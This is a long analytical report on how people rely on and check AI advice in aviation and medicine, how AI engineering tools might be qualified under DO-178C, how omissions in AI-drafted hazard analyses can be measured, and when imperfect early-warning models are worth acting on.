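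Few experiments so far have given aviation professionals wrong advice from a modern AI system and counted how often they caught it. *A Pilot Study* (2025), by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, came close to doing this. In the study, 23 pilots, many with only a private licence, flew a light aircraft from a simulated mountain airport in extreme heat, in scenarios based on real accidents. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to the aircraft's manuals. The other group had LISA, a system that compared the aircraft's state with past accidents and issued short alerts unprompted.

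In the first scenario, the engine was losing power, and the only sign was a slightly low reading on one gauge. All 11 pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident.

In the second scenario the engine was sound, but the pilots needed to take off with the flaps up, contrary to what most learn on training aircraft. By then nine of the 11 had given up on the language model. The two who consulted it got wrong advice about the flaps that matched their training, and both crashed. The right setting was in the aircraft's 419-page handbook, which they'd had unlimited time to study before the flight.

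Arnold and colleagues describe these crashes as the first simulated fatal accidents to result from a language model's invented answer. They may be, but they are weak evidence about the model's effect, because five of the nine pilots who didn't consult it also crashed. Every pilot with LISA cleared the mountains, but LISA's advice was good, so the experiment can't show whether those pilots would have recognized a bad alert or followed it just as readily.

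Most trials with air traffic controllers have not measured whether they check advice before acting on it. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a trial of how transparency can foster trust, in which 17 expert controllers monitored a remote airfield with the help of AI. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. For industrial work, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a language-model chat interface with an ordinary dashboard, but measured how willing people said they were to rely on each. The pilots who shut down their engines give good reason to doubt that such answers match what people do.

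In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets answered first, then saw advice supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, they switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education.

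Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about the same rate as the public. This figure probably overstates how often cadets resisted correct advice. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and required no change.

### Doctors with right and wrong advice

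Medicine has better measurements, because researchers can give doctors real cases with known answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's answers in radiography before and after they saw AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students).

Other experiments found far larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong, so the radiologists had plenty of chances to become suspicious. But the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong,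 and the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how physicians responded to correct and wrong advice from a language model. Physicians adopted correct advice 64% of the time when their own answer was wrong, and resisted wrong advice 65% of the time when their own answer was right, though the second figure has a wide margin of uncertainty (51% to 78%).

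Some of this variation comes from who takes part and how much they care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online volunteers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. The four that found no bias all used experts on realistic tasks. That is encouraging for aviation, but the mammogram experiment also used experts on a realistic task, and even the most experienced of them misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Developers therefore can't assume that their users will catch wrong advice as often as the participants in someone else's experiment did.

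### When a poorly checked aid still helps

An aid can be worth having even if people check it badly. Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of cases and its users catch 40% of those errors, slightly more than the students did in 1999. The other 60% get through, so the aid leads to a wrong decision in 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of cases.

If the same people would be wrong in 3% of cases without the aid, using it removes more than half of their errors. If they would be wrong in only 0.5% of cases, using it more than doubles their errors, and they would have to catch 75% of the aid's errors to do as well as they would without it.

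This calculation assumes that users never reject good advice. If they wrongly overrule 1% of the correct recommendations, that adds 0.98 percentage points and brings the total error rate to about 2.2%. Without review, the error rate would be 2%, so the review makes the results slightly worse. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

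### What makes people check less

A good record is one of the main reasons people stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Repetition has a similar effect. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which over-reliance grew as people kept using an aid. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a planner reviews 20 a day, the planner will see a wrong one about every 50 working days. Few people could stay suspicious for that long. (Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, because people start to disregard the alarm.)

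The pilots' unions want people to keep sole decision-making authority, but pilots themselves may not want to review everything. In a study that the same paper draws on, pilots said they would not blindly trust AI but rejected having to check every recommendation. That is understandable, since an aid that needs a full check each time saves little work.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are also more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is hard to confirm independently. A pilot can check a suggested radio frequency against the published one in seconds, but the FAA staff who review SMART's traffic forecasts have nothing so simple to check them against.

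The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in about 7% of cases, and time pressure did not make it more frequent. There may have been too few cases to detect a difference, and the results suggest that wrong advice may lead to larger errors under time pressure. An aid doesn't necessarily free up time for checking. The students in Skitka's experiment found the task equally difficult with and without the aid, and tracked the target no better when they had it.

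Explanations are meant to help people judge advice, and pilots' associations have asked for them, but they have performed poorly in experiments. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. They did not improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer and its confidence. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a language model and found no significant difference in accuracy or over-reliance.

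When the physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, their adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Some may have seen support in a source because they already agreed with the answer. Even so, a citation that makes wrong advice look well founded could be worse than no citation.

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study of air traffic controllers, found that they were less likely to want an explanation when the AI's solution to a conflict between aircraft matched their own. A controller who makes the same mistake as the AI may therefore be unlikely to check the advice or the explanation closely, though this is when checking is most needed.

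Displayed confidence has a similar weakness. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they had assigned the labels at random, and advice labelled "extensively tested" was no more likely to be right. The cadets' behaviour would be sensible if the labels were honest, but misleading labels would make it dangerous.

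### Which remedies work

Deciding before seeing the advice is among the best-supported safeguards against following wrong advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers' answers matched misleading advice less often if they had made their own judgement first. This may also partly explain why the cadets and pathologists, who gave an initial answer, followed relatively little wrong advice.

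The drawback of having people decide before they see advice is that they become attached to their first answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants made a decision and saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed. They kept a correct first answer 84% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, but they also kept a wrong first answer 41% of the time when the advice was right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice in the usual way. A designer might still choose this arrangement where following bad advice is much more dangerous than ignoring good advice.

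Training can reduce errors of commission, depending on what it teaches. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Those with ordinary training, who learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, followed 64% of the wrong ones. Those told that they *must* verify followed 55%, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. Those taught about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed 43%. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

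Two common safeguards made no difference in the same experiment: adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and adding a second student to the crew to share responsibility for monitoring. The second result may not apply to airline crews, because the student also had arithmetic problems to solve and an airline's first officer has far more training. Even so, an organisation shouldn't assume that a second reviewer halves the number of missed errors.

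There is only weak evidence that making people accountable improves their checking. Pilots' performance did not change significantly when Mosier and colleagues tried to make them feel accountable. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Naming the person responsible in a procedure may therefore not be enough to improve checking.

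A different approach is to change the kind of support the aid offers. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight. The support included finished recommendations and continuous information that helped the pilots work towards their own decision. Continuous support helped them think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. These gains don't show how many wrong recommendations the pilots would catch.

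Other remedies are so far mainly recommendations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a potential mitigation. Both are sensible, but Alberdi (2009) cautioned that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, don't address all the causes of apparent over-reliance. Skitka's results for errors of omission are consistent with that warning.

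### What long use does to skill

People can catch an aid's mistakes only if they can do at least part of the task themselves, and long use of the aid may erode that ability. Inside Science described a simulator study in which Casner's team gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures, such as a faulty airspeed indicator or altimeter. The pilots were fairly good at noticing that something was wrong, but poor at working out what it was. The team recommended more practice to keep cognitive skills from eroding. Casner also said that instructors weren't really teaching pilots how to plan an investigation of a fault, so pilots may never have learned some of the missing skills.

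Colonoscopy, which the review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* also points to, provides a before-and-after comparison. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But it covered only the three months before and the three months after the introduction, a very short time in which to lose a skill.

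Lost skill also makes an aid look better than it is. In the worked example, people made wrong decisions in 1.2% of cases with the aid and 0.5% without it. If years of use raise their unaided error rate to 2%, the aid will appear to reduce errors in a new comparison, even though people make more errors with it than they originally made without it. An organisation should therefore measure unaided performance before it introduces the aid and keep the result.

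### Showing that human review is a safeguard

A rule that staff must review every output does not show how many errors they catch. A developer who wants to claim the review as a safeguard should measure that number by planting known errors in simulated or replayed work. The errors should include missing warnings as well as wrong recommendations. The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, already used to the aid and working with their usual workload and time limits.

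The number of planted errors a test needs depends on the catch rate being claimed. Reviewers would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. To show with the same confidence a catch rate of 99 in 100, which would justify moving down a row in aviation's severity table, they would have to catch 299 out of 299. None of the groups in these experiments came close to that.

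The developer must also show that reviewers have information that doesn't come from the aid, enough time to use it, and permission to reject the aid's output. Rejections of correct output count against the review. The final comparison should include people with the aid, the same people without it, and the aid alone.

Once the system is in service, records can show whether the review is becoming a formality. For air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes accepting, overriding and modifying a recommendation, and notes that existing systems log every action controllers take. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* describes an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy as one sign of excessive reliance. In the worked example, where users reject only bad advice, they accept 99.2% of the recommendations from an aid that is right 98% of the time. As with SMART, the records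 also need to include each case's outcome.

People can come to rely too heavily on the aid and lose skills over time, so the organisation should repeat the test with planted errors after a year of use. If people catch 90% of the errors in the first month but only 40% a year later, the safety case should use the 40% figure.

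## AI-generated hazard analyses and the verification they need

Engineers also receive AI advice long before a system enters service. A language model can draft a list of hazards, write requirements and tests, or judge whether a design complies with a regulation. Later work depends on these outputs, even though they don't control anything. If a hazard analysis leaves out a failure condition, nobody gives that failure a severity, an assurance level or a test, and the aircraft may enter service with no protection against it.

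Aviation already has a rule for engineering tools that can make mistakes. Under the software standard DO-178C and its companion DO-330, a tool needs qualification if developers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is evidence that people can trust the tool without that check.

### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C has three criteria for the tools that need qualification:

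- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could put an error into it. Compilers and code generators are examples.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and developers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but developers claim credit only for the check that it performs.

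The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives these levels:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
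| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 for the most critical software because DO-178C relies on several verification filters in a row, and a criterion 2 tool removes one. Rapita Systems, a tool vendor, gives the example of engineers who test a model of the software and then generate code from it with a qualified generator. If they skip some checks on the code because the model passed, they are relying on the model-testing tool for code it never examined.

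At TQL-5, the tool's user specifies what the tool must do on the project and runs it to show that it does. At TQL-4, according to Pothon, the documents must also describe every function in the tool and give more detail about its architecture, and someone must verify that the tool matches them. A team that can't get this information may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it can then claim credit only for the check the tool performs.

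### A model that drafts tests and a model that reviews them

A language model that drafts tests for level A software needs no qualification if engineers check every test against the requirements. If they run the tests unreviewed, criterion 3 seems to apply, because a bad test can miss an error in the software but can't introduce one. The model would then need qualification at TQL-5. Pothon also places a similar tool, which turns test cases into detailed procedures, under criterion 3. If the team also uses the unreviewed tests to justify doing fewer code reviews, criterion 2 applies and the model needs TQL-4.

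A second model that reviews the tests needs no qualification if an engineer still reviews them all. If its approval replaces the engineer's review, the model falls under criterion 3, or under criterion 2 if the team also uses that approval to drop other work. A model that wrote the flight software would need TQL-1 if nobody verified the code.

TQL-5 looks achievable for a language model because it doesn't require anyone to explain the model's inner workings. But the same prompt can produce different tests on different days, which makes a demonstration less convincing, and the evidence applies only to the version tested. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a conventional program-verification tool, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification, and developers release new versions of language models often. TQL-4 looks out of reach for now because nobody can list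 every function of a general-purpose model, so engineers will usually have to verify the output.

Using one model to check another doesn't remove this need. Pothon rejects the use of two dissimilar tools as a general alternative to qualification, and says developers must assess each tool separately. Two models may also share a misunderstanding. If both read "below 1,000 feet" as including exactly 1,000 feet, the first will write a wrong test and the second will approve it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

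A more promising option is to qualify a simple checker instead of the complicated tool. In a 2017 report for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated this for a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a design has a required property. The model checker would produce a certificate of its proof, and only the separate program that checks the certificate would need qualification. This should work for AI output too, as long as a program can check whether the output is correct.

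### Choosing a check for each unit of work

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, extends this idea to a whole engineering project. Engineers divide the project into units of work, each small enough for one form of AI participation and one kind of assurance to suit all of it. They then assign each unit to one of six regimes:

| Regime | Role of AI | Who or what produces or accepts the result | Guarantee |
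|---|---|---|---|
| A | Produces it | A deterministic checker | Every accepted output satisfies the approved rule, if the checker is sound |
| B | Produces it | A statistically calibrated gate | A limit on the error rate among accepted outputs |
| C[adjudicate] | Drafts it | An authorised person who accepts or rejects the draft | Nobody releases a draft without recorded acceptance |
| C[assist] | Advises | An authorised person who does the work | AI material remains labelled as advice |
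| D | None | An established conventional tool | No AI output replaces the tool's |
| E | None | Usually people | No AI output contributes |

Engineers choose a type for each unit by applying these tests in order. They keep an established tool if AI would add nothing of value (D), exclude AI where it can't help or the rules don't permit it (E), and limit it to advice where its output isn't allowed to become the final product (C[assist]). For the remaining units, they choose A if a suitable checker exists, B if a calibrated gate exists, and otherwise C[adjudicate]. Type B requires a task that recurs many times under similar conditions, so it can't be used for a one-off design.

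Each unit also has a record of its requirement, its regime, the evidence behind it and, usually, a fallback for when a check rejects the AI's output. Nobody may use AI in the unit until that evidence is complete.

Types A and B depend on what Tan calls an approved formalization, a yes-or-no rule Ŝ(i, o) that can be applied to an input i and an output o. The rule captures a stated part of the requirement, which engineers usually write in ordinary language. A sound checker guarantees only that accepted outputs satisfy Ŝ, so an output can pass and still be wrong if the rule leaves out part of the requirement.

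Tan derives a condition for when such a gate improves on the existing process. Let P be the share of cases that the gate accepts and q the existing process's error rate *on those cases*. Among the accepted outputs, let η be the share that break the rule and γ the share that satisfy the rule but not the requirement. If the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the existing process would, the share of correct results rises by at least

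P × (q − η − γ).

For example, suppose the gate accepts 60% of cases, and engineers would have got 5% of those wrong. If η is 1% and γ is 2%, correct results rise by at least 0.6 × 2% = 1.2 percentage points. But if the gate accepts only easy cases that engineers would have got wrong 1% of the time, the gate makes the results worse. A developer who compares the AI with the engineers' error rate across all cases could miss this.

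Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, wrote a program to generate the spar's geometry. A deterministic checker measured the geometry, which passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The highest stress that counted for the spar's flange was 246.5 megapascals, about half of the 469 megapascals at which the metal would yield.

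Despite this apparently comfortable pass, the stress criteria went to human judgement because the result had not settled as the calculation used a finer mesh. The approved rule allowed a change of no more than 5% between the last two meshes, and the result had changed by 26%. Although the calculation is well understood, the rule had anticipated misleading stress peaks only where the spar is clamped, and this peak was at the other end, where the load is applied.

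The study shows that engineers can apply the framework, but it provides little evidence of how well the framework works. Tan ran it once and made all the human judgements, and one accepted program is not enough to estimate how often Claude's programs would pass. A checker could accept AI work in only one of the 17 units, and ten units depended on human judgement.

Most of a hazard analysis would also depend on human judgement. A checker can confirm that every listed hazard has a severity and refers to a real part of the aircraft, but no program can confirm that the list is complete. An AI-drafted list would therefore fall under C[adjudicate], which guarantees that an authorised person accepted the list but not that the person was right to do so.

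### Hazard scenarios from incident reports

HaGen, the scenario generator described in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, is a good test of this arrangement. It draws on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential incident reports from pilots, controllers and others.

In HaGen, the analyst chooses an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft, and can add conditions, such as an airline flight on final approach in clear weather. A language model then fills in a form with contributing factors, including the weather, the phase of flight and any failed component, and writes a narrative of how they combined. To help the analyst judge the scenario, HaGen adds a plausibility score and links to the most similar real reports, taken from a set that the model did not use.

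The score measures how much precedent a scenario has. For a scenario with p factors, HaGen considers combinations of each size from one factor to p, finds the fraction of each size that has occurred at least once with the chosen outcome, and adds up the fractions. Suppose the factors are icing and a radio failure, and the outcome is an emergency landing. If past reports include icing alone and icing with a radio failure, but the analysis counts no precedent for radio failure by itself, the score is 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5 out of a possible 2. The score is not a probability, because a combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times. It also favours familiar hazards over new ones.

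A variant called HaGen+ uses a search algorithm to choose the factors, looking for combinations that have precedents but differ from any single past event. The language model then writes only the narrative.

HaGen's developers set aside 1,993 of 9,964 reports for testing. They compared three small language models, with and without extra training on past reports, and with and without three sample reports in the prompt. Each of the 12 configurations produced 20 scenarios for each of ten outcomes. An output was invalid if, for example, it broke the required format or had the wrong outcome.

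The lowest rate of invalid outputs was 4%, but the developers chose a configuration with 13% because its scenarios were closer to real events. They measured this with Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets of factors and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Two scenarios with ten factors each that share six would be 0.57 apart. Scenarios from the chosen configuration averaged 0.54 from the nearest test report, compared with 0.80 for the configuration with the fewest invalid outputs. HaGen did about as well on this measure as earlier methods that produce factors without a narrative. HaGen+ produced no invalid outputs, because the search algorithm fills in the form.

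The developers report as a headline result that adding sample reports to the prompt raised the share of valid outputs by an average of 52%. That average includes the models with extra training, which mostly failed without samples. Among the other models, the share rose only from 70% to about 74%.

HaGen's developers place it at EASA's Level 1A because analysts still judge each scenario's severity and decide whether to keep it, and because it replaces no required assessment. By the logic of tool qualification, HaGen would not need to be qualified. The developers say formal acceptance would still require trials on real certification projects, a definition of the conditions in which the model may be used, and monitoring for invented content.

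The evaluation shows that HaGen's scenarios resemble real incidents, but it doesn't show how many kinds of incident HaGen leaves out. A generator that wrote 20 versions of the same common event for each outcome could score well. The developers could test for omissions by reversing the comparison. They would find the generated scenario nearest to each of the 1,993 test reports and count the reports that have no close match.

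Even perfect coverage of the reports would under-represent catastrophes, because people can report only what they noticed and survived. HaGen's developers also left out the fields that describe a second aircraft, partly to keep the prompt short. Its list of factors therefore can't properly describe a collision like the one over Überlingen.

### An assistant for drone rules

A compliance assistant can make a similar mistake by leaving out an exception. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) tests an assistant that searches EASA's drone rules and answers questions using only the passages it finds. It can also suggest an approval route and a risk level for a planned flight. A qualified person remains responsible for the conclusions.

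When questions used the same terms as the rules, the search found the right passage every time, but the retrieved text fully supported only half of the answers. When the search found weak or scattered evidence, the assistant tended to write plausible answers that omitted conditions, exceptions or thresholds. A drone operator might learn that a flight is allowed, but not that it must stay below a certain height.

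For five sample operations, 81.8% of the assistant's classifications were correct overall, but only 66.6% of its suggested approval routes were. These figures are rough at best, because five operations counted once each can't give an accuracy of 66.6%, and several of the search results don't fit the stated number of questions either.

The researchers ran each classification ten times and took the most common answer. The assistant's rating of the risk from other aircraft was the same in 96.7% of runs but correct in only 80.3% of cases. When the rating was wrong, asking again usually produced the same mistake, so agreement between runs does not replace checking the rating against the rules.

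### Why reviewers miss what isn't on the list

HaGen and the drone assistant both depend on expert review to make their outputs safe to use, but review works much better for false entries than for missing ones. Suppose a draft lists brake failure as a possible cause of radio failure. An engineer can check the wiring, see that the two systems share nothing, and delete the entry. But if the draft omits a hydraulic pump shared by the brakes and the steering, nothing in it prompts the engineer to look for one. The engineer has to think of the hazard independently, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

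A missing hazard also has worse consequences than a false one, because it can go unnoticed through design and testing, while a false one wastes some hours of analysis. Experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect reviewers to find the missing hazards. Training helped Skitka's students resist wrong instructions from an aid, but it did not help them notice what the aid had missed.

AI reviewers can also overlook missing requirements. *Two Truths and A Lie* (2026), a benchmark of language models that assess requirements, includes a task in which the model judges each requirement individually. A model doing that task can find a badly written requirement but can't detect that a requirement is missing.

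Dividing the work between software and people can create another gap, which Tan calls "review narrowing". If reviewers look only at what the software can't check, anything assigned to neither goes unexamined.

One remedy is to make gaps in an AI draft visible. In the long-established hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team checks each part of a plant against guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". If an AI draft has to fill in a grid of every part and every guideword, a reviewer can see which cells are empty. However, a grid is poor at showing combinations of problems. At Überlingen, a disabled phone line, a lone controller and contradictory manuals would have been in three separate cells. A tool like HaGen may be most useful for suggesting such combinations after engineers have made their own list.

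### Measuring omissions with an independent list

Engineers can measure what an AI-generated hazard analysis misses by listing the system's hazards themselves before they see it, then comparing the two lists. If they read the AI's draft first, they may repeat its gaps.

Suppose the engineers find 40 real hazards. The AI's list contains 50 after reviewers remove the false ones, and 32 hazards are on both lists. The AI has found 32 of the engineers' 40 hazards, so its miss rate on those hazards is 20%. Together, the lists contain 40 + 50 − 32 = 58 different hazards.

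The overlap also gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. If the AI's 50 hazards are 80% of all hazards, there should be 50 / 0.8 = 62.5 in total, so about four or five are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of the next catch have marks.

The estimate is better treated as a minimum. It assumes that hazards the engineers overlook are no harder for the AI to find than others, but both are likely to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. This makes the overlap between their lists too large and the estimated total too low. If the engineers and the model both learned from the same incident reports, both lists could also omit a kind of failure that has never occurred, and the omission would not affect the calculation.

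If the AI finds 32 of 40 hazards, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 91%, because the sample is small. The team should decide beforehand what counts as a match, since "loss of braking" and "brake failure on a wet runway" could be one hazard or two. It should report catastrophic hazards separately, because the AI could find 39 minor hazards and still miss the one that could destroy the aircraft.

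Doing every analysis twice would use up the time that AI saves. An organisation could instead test the AI by comparing its hazard list with an independent one for a sample of projects, and again whenever the model changes. Between those comparisons, it could test the reviewers by deleting a few known hazards from a finished list and counting how many they put back.

### Recording reasons as engineers make decisions

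Some engineers think using AI early could also improve the evidence for certification. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, argues that engineers often reconstruct the reasons for a design when a certification review is due, and by then they may have forgotten some. If working with AI required them to record each reason, its source and how certain it was at the time, the evidence would be "richer, earlier, and more auditable".

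Ji's example is a braking requirement from the specification of SysML, a language for describing engineering systems. Under this requirement, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 10 metres on a poor road. Asked where the 10 metres came from, Claude found no explanation in the file. It calculated that stopping in that distance would take about 3.9 g, more than tyres can provide on any surface. The answer was useful, but the physics came from Claude's training, and the file didn't show who had chosen the figure or whether it was a firm requirement or a placeholder.

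This is good evidence that design records can lack reasons, but not that AI drafts will supply them. Ji tried three prompts on one example, did not compare projects with and without AI, and calls for empirical research. AI could also make the records worse. Asked to justify the 10 metres, a language model could write a convincing explanation that nobody had in mind when choosing the figure. The extra documentation would then leave a reviewer with less idea of what the engineers had considered. For this reason, Ji wants AI contributions labelled and reviewed, with a named person responsible for each statement in the record.

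The wing-spar study gives some support to recording decisions early. Tan fixed the stress rule before seeing any results, so nobody could adjust it afterwards to make the spar pass. But engineers can fix a rule in advance without AI. To find out what AI adds, researchers could have some teams record their reasons with its help and others without. A year later, outside reviewers would explain each decision from the record alone, and researchers would check those explanations against notes taken when the decisions were made.

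## When an unreliable output is still a useful early warning

Some hazards will get past every design review, and somebody has to notice them in service. AI models can help by picking out flights, parts or landing approaches that look likely to go wrong, though many of their warnings are false. A warning that is usually wrong may still be a good reason to look at a gauge or call a technician, because a needless check takes little time or effort, but it is not a good enough reason to divert an airliner.

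Four quantities determine what a warning is good for:

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system warns about.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful cases in which it warns anyway.
- Predictive value is the share of warnings that are true.
- Lead time is the time between the warning and the event.

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most of a system's warnings can be false if the failures it monitors for are rare. Suppose a model monitors 1,000,000 flights, 100 of which are heading for a dangerous failure. If it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gives 90 true warnings and misses ten failures. It also gives false warnings for 1% of the other 999,900 flights, or 9,999 flights. Only 90 of the 10,089 warnings, or about 0.9%, are true.

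The predictive value is low mainly because the events are rare. If 10,000 of the million flights were heading for failure, the same model would give 9,000 true warnings and 9,900 false ones, so 48% of its warnings would be true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that people who work with an alarm can estimate its predictive value fairly well from experience, but not its sensitivity or false-alarm rate. A crew that sees mostly false warnings could therefore conclude that the model is poor even if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are good.

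Only 0.9% of flights with a warning are heading for failure, but that is about 89 times the rate among all flights, so the warning is still informative.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a response costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event is really coming. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The response is therefore worthwhile when

p > C / L.

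This is the cost-loss rule, and it applies just as well to an uncertain hurricane forecast as to an engine.

If the loss is 1,000, a check costing 1 is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 0.1%, and a diversion costing 50 is worthwhile only above 5%. The probability after a warning is 0.9%, so the crew should check but not divert. Checking all 10,089 flagged flights would cost 10,089 and could avoid losses of up to 90,000. Diverting them all would cost 504,450, more than five times what it could save. Checking every flight without the model would cost 1,000,000 to avoid losses of at most 100,000, so the model is useful because it narrows the checks to about 1% of flights.

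L includes only the loss that the response can avoid. If the check finds the fault half the time, L falls to 500 and the threshold for checking doubles to 0.2%. If the warning comes too late to act on, L is zero and no check is worthwhile, however accurate the warning is.

### What a second test adds

The check can also justify the more expensive response. Suppose the check is a second test with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, whose errors are independent of the first test's. It will confirm 81 of the 90 true warnings and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. The probability of an event after a confirmed warning is 81/181, or about 45%, which easily justifies the diversion.

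| What the crew know | Flights | Events among them | Probability | Worthwhile response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the average | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | None |
| First test silent | 989,911 | 10 | 0.001% | None |
| First test warns | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | Check |
| Both tests warn | 181 | 81 | 45% | Diversion |

The checks and the 181 diversions together cost about 19,000 and avoid losses of 81,000. But the second test wrongly rules out nine events that the first caught.

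All this depends on the two tests making mistakes independently. If the second repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 0.9% however many times the crew run it. Even partial overlap keeps the probability low. Suppose a worn sensor feeds both tests and causes half of the false warnings. The second test will confirm about 5,000 false warnings along with the 81 true ones, and the probability will be only 1.6%. In this example, a shared cause behind just 15% of the false warnings lowers the probability to 5%, where the diversion is no longer worthwhile.

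A second model trained on the same flights, or a second analysis of the same gearbox vibration data, may add very little because it can repeat the first one's errors. Checking a different physical sign is better, for example by having a technician open the panel and look at the part. Engineers can also measure how often the errors overlap by running both tests on flights known to be uneventful. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, both should give a false warning on about one flight in 10,000. If both do so on one in 500, the tests share a source of error, and the probability of a real problem after two warnings is about 4%.

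### Conditions for using an early warning

An organisation can reasonably use an output this uncertain if it meets these conditions:

- The lead time is long enough for someone to make the check and then act on the result. SMART's traffic forecasts, which come hours ahead, pass this test easily.
- The first response is cheap and reversible, such as taking a measurement or looking at a part during the next turnaround.
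- A named person or desk receives the warning and has the job of checking it.
- The check uses information that doesn't come from the warning system.
- The recipient can cope with the number of alarms.
- Nobody relaxes existing alarms or inspections because the new system is silent.

Whether a warning seems worth having can depend on who receives it. In the example, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year would get about four warnings a year but a true one only about every 28 years, and would almost certainly come to think the warning was broken. A maintenance desk at an airline with 1,500 flights a day would get about 15 warnings a day, with a true one roughly every week. At 20 minutes per check, the desk would spend five hours a day on checks and would regularly see evidence that they are worth doing.

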